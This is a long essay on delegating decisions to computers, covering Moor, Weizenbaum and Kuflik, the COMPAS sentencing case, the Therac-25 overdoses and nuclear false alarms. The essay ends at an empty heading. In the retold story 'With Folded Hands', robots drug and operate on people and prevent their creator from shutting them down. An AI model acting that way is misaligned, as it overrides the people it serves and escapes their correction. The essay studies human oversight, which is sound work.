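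Moor held that the only decisions computers should never make are those that choose people's most basic goals and values or set the priorities among them. People can judge any other decision by whether it serves their goals, but they have no further standard for judging the goals themselves. Moor thought this still left many decisions open to computers, because people seldom change their basic goals.

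Moor also argued that people have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent at, how anyone has shown it, and why a computer should decide in that situation. If a company announces that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff, the computer may only have listed the 20% of employees with the least seniority, while a manager decided to dismiss them. He feared that economic pressure would discourage such questions.

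### Does Weizenbaum confuse information with competence?

Moor's criticism is fair for part of Weizenbaum's argument. If a computer is alien to human affairs only because it has not lived a human life, then it lacks knowledge that it might acquire second-hand, as male obstetricians learn about childbirth. Weizenbaum needed to show that some of this knowledge can never be acquired second-hand, not just assert it with the word "necessarily".

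But Weizenbaum had already granted that the computer might decide correctly, so missing information can't be his whole complaint. A patient with an infection mainly wants the right drug, but a convicted defendant is owed more than the right sentence. Someone should also hear what he has to say, blame him on the community's behalf and answer for the sentence. If a lottery happened to give every defendant the sentence a good judge would have given, the defendants could still object to the lottery, and more information would not meet their objection.

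*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, similarly argues that decisions by computers need not be morally worse than human ones but differ in kind, because someone harmed by a moral agent can say that they have been wronged. The philosopher Thompson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would not let a computer judge people unless it could recognise that it shared in their humanity. Without that recognition, Thompson argues, the computer would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for its judgments.

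In Moor's terms, these are objections to giving the computer power, whatever its ability. He allowed that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make some decisions, but he did not say what they were. Weizenbaum's view is therefore strongest for judges, and perhaps for therapists, and weak for choosing an antibiotic. Even for judges, if a program's sentences were much more consistent than theirs, insisting on a human decision would keep some defendants in prison for extra years.

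### Can people keep values out of ordinary decisions?

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that people cannot keep to Moor's prohibition, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. The invented ambulance program, for example, ranked villagers against city residents by counting every minute equally, though nobody had requested a ranking. A program that recommends antibiotics likewise has to weigh a better chance of cure against a greater risk of kidney damage.

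Moor could reply that the designers chose these weights and the computer only applied them. That is a good answer when somebody did choose them, but often they come from old data or a default setting. The prohibition then amounts to a duty to find the trade-offs inside a system and have a person settle them, which is laborious but possible.

Even a goal that people have chosen themselves can go badly wrong. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They cook, build and drive well, but then they stop people from doing anything risky, including most of what people enjoy. Those who remain unhappy receive drugs or brain surgery. The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, had built them after his earlier discoveries led to a terrible war, and he had made sure that no human could tamper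 with them. He tries to destroy them but fails, and they operate on his brain. Underhill, the main character, can safely do nothing except sit with folded hands and pretend to be content.

Sledge chose the humanoids' basic goal for them, and it closely resembles Moor's examples of basic values, which include promoting human life and happiness and reducing suffering. Moor's remarks about priorities do apply, because the humanoids decide each day that safety outweighs freedom. But they do so through thousands of small decisions, such as taking away a kitchen knife, and no single one looks like a choice of basic values. Weizenbaum's complaint fits the story more directly, because the humanoids treat people as bodies to protect rather than as whole persons.

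### Handing over a task without giving up oversight

Arthur Kuflik, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, looked for conditions under which people could responsibly hand over decisions to computers. *Computers in control* (1999), which Weckert reprinted beside Moor's paper in *Computer Ethics* (2007), separates six meanings of "responsible". A computer can be responsible for a decision by causing it, as a storm is responsible for a fallen tree. It can also be responsible for a function, as the heart is for pumping blood. Neither makes it answerable to anyone. The people who give it a function remain answerable, and Kuflik argued that they must also keep "oversight responsibility", reviewing its performance and taking the job back if necessary.

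This does not require a veto over every action. Kuflik's model is a patient who follows a good doctor's advice, though she could not have worked it out herself, but leaves if the doctor turns up drunk and prescribes something bizarre. Similarly, he thought a pilot should not override an autopilot that is more reliable than human pilots overall just to save a little fuel, but should if it is flying the plane into a mountain. A system can be better on average and still be worse in situations that people can recognise, and for those he favoured a narrow power to intervene. Even where such a power would do more harm than good, he thought people had to remain able to review the arrangement and end it.

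Kuflik doubted that he and Moor really disagreed, since Moor also insisted on a continuing responsibility. Moor raised the difficulty that programs can develop beyond what their programmers wrote. Kuflik replied that whoever made a program capable of changing itself is still responsible for what follows. His reply assigns the blame, but it doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell what has changed in the program. Sledge would have failed Kuflik's test on the day he switched the humanoids on, because he had given up the power to take the job back.

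Kuflik also found a limit on delegation that would hold even if computers were perfectly reliable. He imagined "Gift-Perfect", a program that picks a birthday present a man's mother would like, orders it and pays for it. It might choose better than he would, but the present would no longer express his thought for her. The point of a crossword, too, is to solve it oneself. Kuflik comes close to Weizenbaum in holding that the value of some activities depends partly on who does them. Sentencing is arguably such an activity, though choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient is not.

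### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

Courts have had to take a position on this. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from criminal records and an interview. He scored as high risk. The judge cited the scores, among other factors, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

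Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company, Northpointe, kept its method secret, that a score based on groups of people denied him an individual sentence, and that the program improperly used his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could check the answers and records behind the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

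The court did limit how judges may use such scores. They may consider them when deciding, for example, whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, but the score must not be the determining factor. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have found the program more likely to misclassify minority offenders as high risk.

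The ruling leaves the power to sentence with a person, as Weizenbaum wanted, and lets a program advise, as Moor would have allowed. It does much less to meet Moor's demand for evidence of competence, because a judge who is warned that a score may mislead still doesn't know how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Unlike the programs in Weizenbaum's ninth chapter, COMPAS was obscure mainly because its owner would not disclose the method.

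The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. That same year, a Kansas appeals court took a stricter position on disclosure in *State v. Walls*, holding that a defendant had a right to see the full risk assessment the judge had used to set his probation conditions.

Later research supports Johnson's point about values. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a tool cannot in general be fair in both senses if the groups reoffend at different rates.

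A small invented example shows why. Take two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 25 people respectively will reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend:

| | Larger number of reoffenders | Smaller number of reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
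| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 10 ÷ 75 ≈ 13% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a person who would never reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the group with more reoffenders. The designers can even out those error rates, but then a flag will mean different things in the two groups, or the tool will miss a larger share of reoffenders in one of them. More data on the same people cannot settle which kind of fairness matters more. That depends on priorities among values, which Moor said people must decide, and a court that cannot see the method may not know that anyone has made this choice.

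Judges who are given risk scores still apply their own priorities. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave its judges risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes. People with high scores received longer sentences than before, and people with low scores received shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that imprisonment or reoffending fell overall. One reason was that judges often treated young defendants more leniently than the scores suggested. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy.

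## The Therac-25 radiation machine, which missed its operators' corrections

The operators of the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, had less choice about relying on software than a judge, who can set aside a COMPAS score. The machine's software determined whether the beam was safe to switch on, and the operators had almost no other way to check. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died of the effects, including one who already had terminal cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

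### One turntable for two beams

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, which speeds up electrons to form a beam that destroys tumours. Electrons can treat shallow tissue directly, but deeper tumours need X-rays, which the machine produced by firing the electrons at a target. For electron treatment, a turntable moved magnets into the beam's path to spread the beam to a safe concentration. For X-rays, it moved in the target and a cone-shaped filter that evened out the dose. In the turntable's third position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

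The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs an electron current about 100 times as strong as the one used in electron mode. The patient receives an ordinary dose of X-rays when the target and filter are in place, but if they aren't, that current can reach the patient as a concentrated beam of electrons.

Earlier accelerators guarded against this with interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam, and it could run without its computer, which only added convenience. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left many of these checks to software. The program moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches and determined whether treatment could start. One programmer had written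 it over several years, reusing parts of the older machines' code.

### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after surgeons had removed a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and about 500 rads to the whole body kill half the people who receive them.) The operator left him on the table in a shielded room and sat down at her terminal. She typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. As Leveson and Turner reconstruct it, the next few seconds went like this:

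1. The program read the "x", loaded the settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. Meanwhile the operator reached the bottom line of the screen, and the program marked the prescription as complete.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom. All of this took less than eight seconds, and the screen now showed the correct mode.
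3. A separate part of the program read the new mode and set the turntable for electrons.
4. The magnet routine was supposed to look for such changes, but because of a programming error it looked only at the start of the eight seconds. The beam settings therefore stayed as they were for X-rays.
5. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready". She pressed "B" and the beam came on, with the current for one mode and the turntable set for the other.

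Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events the program does not properly control. Here two parts of the program worked from different versions of the same instruction, and the software never compared them.

The machine shut down almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 requested. This reading was too low because the beam had been so intense that it saturated the chambers that measured it.

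The machine also classed the problem as a "treatment pause", the less serious kind, which let the operator continue by pressing "P". The Tyler operator was used to such pauses. A therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator's training had also led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible, and she pressed "P". The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose struck him. The intercom was broken that day and nobody had plugged in the video monitor, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

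Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm, and later of both legs and his voice, and died five months after the accident. Like the supervisor Wiener worried about, the operator had a working switch but lacked the information she needed to use it well, and she approved a second overdose.

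AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the centre put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while setting up treatment for a man with skin cancer on his face. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning for help. He died on 1 May.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practice before he was fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to hurry. The operator's skill at the keyboard had made the fault more likely, and a tester who typed slowly and carefully would have missed it.

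Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then found that the older Therac-20 had the same error that killed two people in Tyler. Its fuses and breakers tended to trip when a new class of students arrived and edited the settings in unusual ways. But its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance there.

The Therac-25 did not learn or have goals. Samuel would have called its faults human ones, and he would have been right, since the programmer's mistake could be found in the code. The case also shows that even a system like this can misread what a person intends. The operator had corrected her entry before she started the beam, and the screen showed the correction. Like the dispatcher in the invented county who typed "hold unit 4", she had good reason to think she had dealt with the problem.

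### A counter that returned to zero

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987, came from a different fault. The patient was due to receive a total of 86 rads. His operator rotated the turntable to the mirror position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position.

While the machine was getting ready, one routine ran several hundred times. On each pass it added 1 to a counter, and as long as the counter was not zero, the program checked the turntable. The counter took up one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so at the top of its range it started again:

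255 + 1 → 0

On every 256th pass, the program therefore skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path, and without the target or the magnets that would have spread it. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". By AECL's preliminary estimate, the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over the two attempts. He died in April, and his family sued, claiming the overdose had shortened his life and added to his suffering.

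AECL repaired the fault by making the program store a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of counting. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would also have prevented the accident, but nine months later nobody had installed them.

Leveson and Turner tied one software error to the two Tyler accidents and another to the sixth accident, but they could not establish which errors had caused the first three. Popular accounts, such as Tom's Hardware's *Notorious software bug was killing people 40 years ago*, often blame a single error for all six.

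### How the manufacturer ruled out an overdose

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985, Yakima | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Surgery, scarring and minor disability |
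| March 1986, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima | 8,000–10,000 | Died after about three months |

The doses are uncertain, because clinics that re-created the faults measured very different amounts.

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a dangerous event and traces its possible causes, with a probability for each. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and wrote that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis". It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion without justifying the figure, and apparently considered only failures of the computer's hardware. The figure therefore left out software errors, the kind of failure that later killed people in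 Tyler.

After the Hamilton accident, in which the display had repeatedly shown "no dose", AECL could not reproduce the malfunction either. It suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position, redesigned that part and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But AECL conceded in its final report that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably software, in which case the redesigned switch did little to prevent another overdose.

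People still believed AECL's safety estimate. When a woman in Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip that December, the hospital's staff considered her chemotherapy as a possible cause and even X-rayed her heating pad. They also asked AECL, which answered that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the accelerator could be at fault, given the improvement in safety that AECL had claimed.

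AECL gave similar answers elsewhere. The physicist in Marietta asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the first Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly said that an overdose was impossible, and the company's engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm checked the machine and found no sign that it could give one.

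A long record of safe use made these denials easier to believe. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book, notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. But a good record covers only conditions that have already occurred. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and during that time its operator was getting faster. The older machines' record revealed even less about the software, because their interlocks had made its errors harmless.

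### What software control made safer

AECL had some reason to trust computers. Fraass (2014) notes that staff routinely made transcription errors when they copied treatment settings by hand, and that hospitals introduced computers to catch them. In *The impact of treatment complexity and computer-control delivery technology on treatment delivery*, Fraass, Lash and colleagues (1998) examined about 114,000 beam deliveries on four machines at one hospital. Staff made errors in 0.16% and 0.27% of deliveries on the two manual machines, compared with 0.05% on the machine that ran entirely under computer control, even though it handled the most complex treatments. The same therapists rotated among all four machines, and the manual figures probably exclude some errors that nobody noticed.

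Hunt, Pastrana and colleagues reviewed ten years of records from a New York cancer centre in *The impact of new technologies on radiation oncology events and trends*. Treatments with manual steps carried four times the risk of those that relied heavily on computers, according to AuntMinnie's *QA records shed light on radiotherapy patient errors*. This is good evidence that computers prevent ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence about disasters, because a count of errors treats a slightly misplaced beam the same as a hundredfold overdose.

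Computers also cause some errors. *Facilitation of radiotherapeutic error by computerized record and verify systems* reviewed 38 treatment errors at the University of Utah and found that the checking software had contributed to nine of them, and that therapists had relied on it too much in all nine. Interlocks can also fail. The IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* describes a failure in Poland in 2001 that affected five patients.

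A machine can have both computer control and interlocks, as the Therac-20 did. The interlock is useful because it doesn't depend on the software being right. Suppose, for illustration, that software and an interlock each fail to stop an overdose once in 10,000 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million. If they share a cause, such as a faulty switch that feeds both, the second safeguard adds much less protection.

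### Repairs and new rules

In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the advice stood until August. The final repairs included a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whereas the software had waited for three high readings. AECL also added an independent gauge of the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985, six months before the first Tyler accident. After any fault in the dose system, operators now had to re-enter the whole prescription instead of just pressing "P". An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results.

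At the time of the accidents, US rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries from medical devices. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, and the FDA expanded its guidelines to cover software. An international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, followed in 2006 and sets stricter requirements for software whose failure could kill.

Looking back after thirty years, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, judged the FDA's later regulation of medical software weak and thought it put more effort into reporting accidents than preventing them. She objected that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on whether a program meets its requirements, although most software accidents happen because the requirements were wrong. The known Therac-25 faults were unusual because they were coding errors, which better checking of the code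 might have caught. She also found that engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software, in aircraft as well as medical devices, and still trusting calculated probabilities over evidence from accidents that had already happened.

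## False alarms in nuclear missile warning systems

Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported at least four nuclear attacks. Each time, somebody found the mistake before anyone fired a missile, but people still disagree about how reassuring that is. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack depend on screens, as the Therac-25's operators did, but they usually have a second source and a few minutes to check it. The Therac-25's operators trusted their screen because they had almost no other way to know what the machine was doing.

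### Thirty minutes or less

*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes the two superpowers' warning systems as they stood in the 1980s. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine seconds after launch, and computers turned the raw data into a usable report within minutes. Radars then picked up the missile in flight. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it about halfway through its flight. Missiles from submarines near the coast would have arrived sooner. The Pershing II missiles that NATO put in Europe could have reached their Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less.

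American warning reports went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed them to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's procedures required a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm an attack.

Launch on warning means firing missiles in retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. Planners considered launch on warning because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. Submarines at sea were not vulnerable in this way, but the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land than the United States did, so it had more reason to launch quickly.

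Suppose, for illustration, that a clear satellite report takes 3 minutes, officers need 3 more to assess it, and sending the order and getting the missiles away takes 8. A leader then has this long to decide:

- 30-minute flight, satellites only: 30 − 3 − 3 − 8 = 16 minutes
- 30-minute flight, waiting for radar: 30 − 15 − 3 − 8 = 4 minutes
- 12-minute flight, satellites only: 12 − 3 − 3 − 8 = −2 minutes

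In the last case nobody has time to decide, so a country that still wanted to launch on warning would have to decide in advance. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed something close to this, for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. The United States would launch about 50 missiles on the evidence of infrared satellites alone. The procedure would be predetermined, and the country's leaders would only judge whether a massive attack was under way. They would formally still make the decision, but the satellite report would be their only evidence, so in practice it would determine what they decided.

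Garwin wanted the missiles to fly unarmed until they received a coded command, so that a mistake would not destroy a city. Borning replied that Soviet officers would see 50 missiles coming and might not wait to learn whether they were armed.

Officials have given accounts of American policy on launch on warning that seem to conflict. A general from the Strategic Air Command told Congress that it was an option the country had and must keep. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, testified that the forces were "operationally geared" for it. Bob Bell, a White House official, denied at a 1999 press conference that the United States had ever had such a strategy, according to a commentary in Warrior Maven. These statements are compatible because forces can train to launch quickly without a policy of doing so, though in a crisis the training might matter more than the policy.

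### Four alarms

On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system indicated with 99.9% certainty that the United States was under massive missile attack. A new radar at Thule, in Greenland, had detected the rising moon. Radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, far longer than one from a missile, and the equipment apparently matched these late echoes to more recent pulses, which made the moon appear much nearer. Borning notes that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying what the system should do.

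The officers had good reasons to doubt the report. It showed more missiles than the Soviet Union owned, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York. The staff at Thule knew about the fault but couldn't warn anyone because an iceberg had cut their cable. By one account, about twenty minutes passed before a Canadian air marshal at NORAD got through to them.

On 9 November 1979, someone loaded a tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer that, through human error, was connected to the live warning system. The exercise was designed to resemble an attack, so little on the screens suggested that the alarm was false. But the satellites and radars themselves had detected no launches, and officers called off the alert after six minutes, by which time ten fighter aircraft had taken off. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*,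 the warning woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to telephone Carter when he learned that it was false.

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed missiles from Soviet territory, and then a Pentagon display showed missiles from submarines. Crews ran to about 100 B-52 bombers and started the engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers conferred and cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. They had noticed that the numbers followed no logical pattern and that different command posts were seeing different attacks.

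Engineers left the equipment as it was, and three days later the error came back. They traced it to one failed chip in a computer that relayed NORAD's findings to the other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles:

missiles detected: 0 → missiles detected: 2

When the chip failed, it put random digits where the zero belonged, and the system used none of the standard checks that catch such errors. The satellites and radars had worked properly. A second sensor would not have prevented the alarm, because the fault was in a later part of the system, but the sensor data did give the officers something to compare their screens with.

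The Soviet alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite system, which reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that he didn't trust the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In a 2013 BBC interview, he recalled that colleagues watching for missiles by other means had seen none, but that protocol required him to go by the computer. He was not sure he was right until 23 minutes had passed and nothing had landed.

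### Why nobody can test the system properly

Borning argued that nobody could be confident enough that warning systems would work, given the possible consequences of a failure, though he did not try to prove that they would fail. Engineers come to trust a complex system by using it for a long time in the conditions it was built for. A nuclear warning system has to work when both sides are on high alert, and no responsible government would repeatedly create such conditions to test its computers. The highest level of American warning conference, which brings in the president, had never met. Wiener had raised the same difficulty about machines that learn war from games.

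Simulations are of limited help because designers test only for the circumstances they have thought of. Mathematical proof can similarly establish only that a program meets its specification. The specification for the 1960 program left out the moon, so a proof would have left it out too. Backups do not always make a system safer either. The first space shuttle carried redundant computers for reliability, but an earlier repair had introduced a fault in how they synchronised, which delayed the launch.

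A crisis also changes how people treat an alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a quiet night is 1 in 100,000, and the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Over 100,000 quiet nights it gives one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so an officer who dismisses an alarm is nearly always right. If a severe crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100 each night, the same number of nights brings 1,000 true alarms and 99 false ones. An officer should now believe the alarm, though he will be wrong about one time in eleven.

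Unrelated events can look like a coordinated attack. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, an American headquarters in Europe received four reports in one night: unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet on the move. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack.

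Borning also worried about the two sides watching each other. If Soviet officers had seen the bombers start their engines in June 1980, they might have raised their own readiness, and the Americans might then have taken that as confirmation of the attack warning. Pentagon officials reported no visible Soviet reaction. An assistant secretary of defense declined to answer a reporter's question about the danger of escalating responses.

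Some of Borning's account is dated, because he was describing a system that ran on 1960s computers and sent critical data without error checks. He agreed that ordinary good engineering would improve it a great deal. But the argument about testing does not depend on the age of the equipment. It is strongest against launch on warning, which requires the system to be right the first time, and much weaker against using computers to inform people who can safely wait.

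### Clifford Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked the courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. Neumann (1985), who edited an online forum about computer risks, circulated his piece "Can a Computer Declare War?" Johnson argued that the policy took away Congress's power to declare war and unlawfully handed presidential powers to subordinates, because the president would have no time to decide.

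A district court dismissed his first suit in July 1984 because it raised political issues that judges were not competent to decide. His lawyer argued the appeal before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985) in July 1985. The judges upheld the dismissal, but on the ground that there was no evidence the government had officially adopted such a policy, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported. A second suit reached the same court in 1988 and also failed, in an opinion by Judge Beezer.

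The first two rulings left Johnson in a difficult position. He could hardly prove what the policy was, because the war plans were secret, and even if he had proved it, a court could still have called the matter political. No court decided whether a president with four minutes and one source of information is really making the decision. The government could have answered that a person had to give the order in any case. That answer correctly describes the chain of command, but it doesn't address Johnson's point about time.

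### Perimeter

Soviet engineers approached the shortage of time from the other end. Their system Perimeter, which went into service in 1985 and which Western writers call the Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Nicholas Thompson described how it worked in *Wired* in 2009, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on. At other times it stays dormant.
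2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they find them, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If the links work and no more explosions follow, it shuts down again after a while.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew can fire rockets that fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

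On this account, Perimeter's crew makes the last decision, so the system does not start a war by itself. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made accidental war less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning and fears losing his missiles has a strong reason to fire at once. He can instead switch on Perimeter and wait, because retaliation will follow even if he dies. Sunlight on clouds could not trigger the system, since it requires actual explosions. This is a good argument against launch on warning, though a country can also give its leaders more time without automation. Blair proposed that the United States withhold any retaliation for 24 hours after an attack, which would require communications that could survive that long.

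Nobody has shown that a Soviet leader ever waited because of Perimeter. The crew would also have to decide with very little information. An accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might look to them like a war, and they couldn't call anyone to check. Borning's objection also applies to Perimeter, because nobody could test it in the conditions it was built for.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it, though an announced system might. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a suicidal strike, but has less reason to doubt a machine that will launch regardless. Such a threat is convincing only to the extent that people cannot call off the launch, which also keeps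 them from stopping one triggered by a false alarm.

### Good judgement or good luck

In a 1980 memo later reported by Time, defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the system would sometimes be misleading, but that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Despite his criticism, Borning also thought that the United States had not come close to launching in 1979 or 1980. People had time to check the warnings, and procedures required them to do so.

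In 1985 testimony, the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that correcting the 46-cent chip, the test procedures and the test facility had cost over $16 million. Another GAO report that year found that false events had not stopped. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, noted in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* "an air of confusion" even after officers had established that the June data were wrong.

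Four successes are weak evidence of a reliable safeguard. If officers had only an even chance of catching each error, they would still catch four in a row one time in sixteen. The public record is also incomplete. In 1987 Borning wrote that he could not find out whether the Soviet system had ever failed in the same way, although Petrov's alarm had happened more than three years earlier.

In each case the officers based their judgement on knowledge that the warning system lacked, such as where Khrushchev was or how a real war would probably begin. They were lucky to be in conditions where judgement could work. The three American alarms came in peacetime, and the 1980 figures were nonsensical. Petrov's alarm came at a more dangerous time. Earlier that month Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, so human control had just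 failed in the same country under the same tension. If Petrov's screen had shown five hundred missiles, he would have lost his best reason to doubt the alarm. The record is therefore a stronger argument for giving people time and independent evidence than for relying on their presence.

### Rules for nuclear weapons and AI

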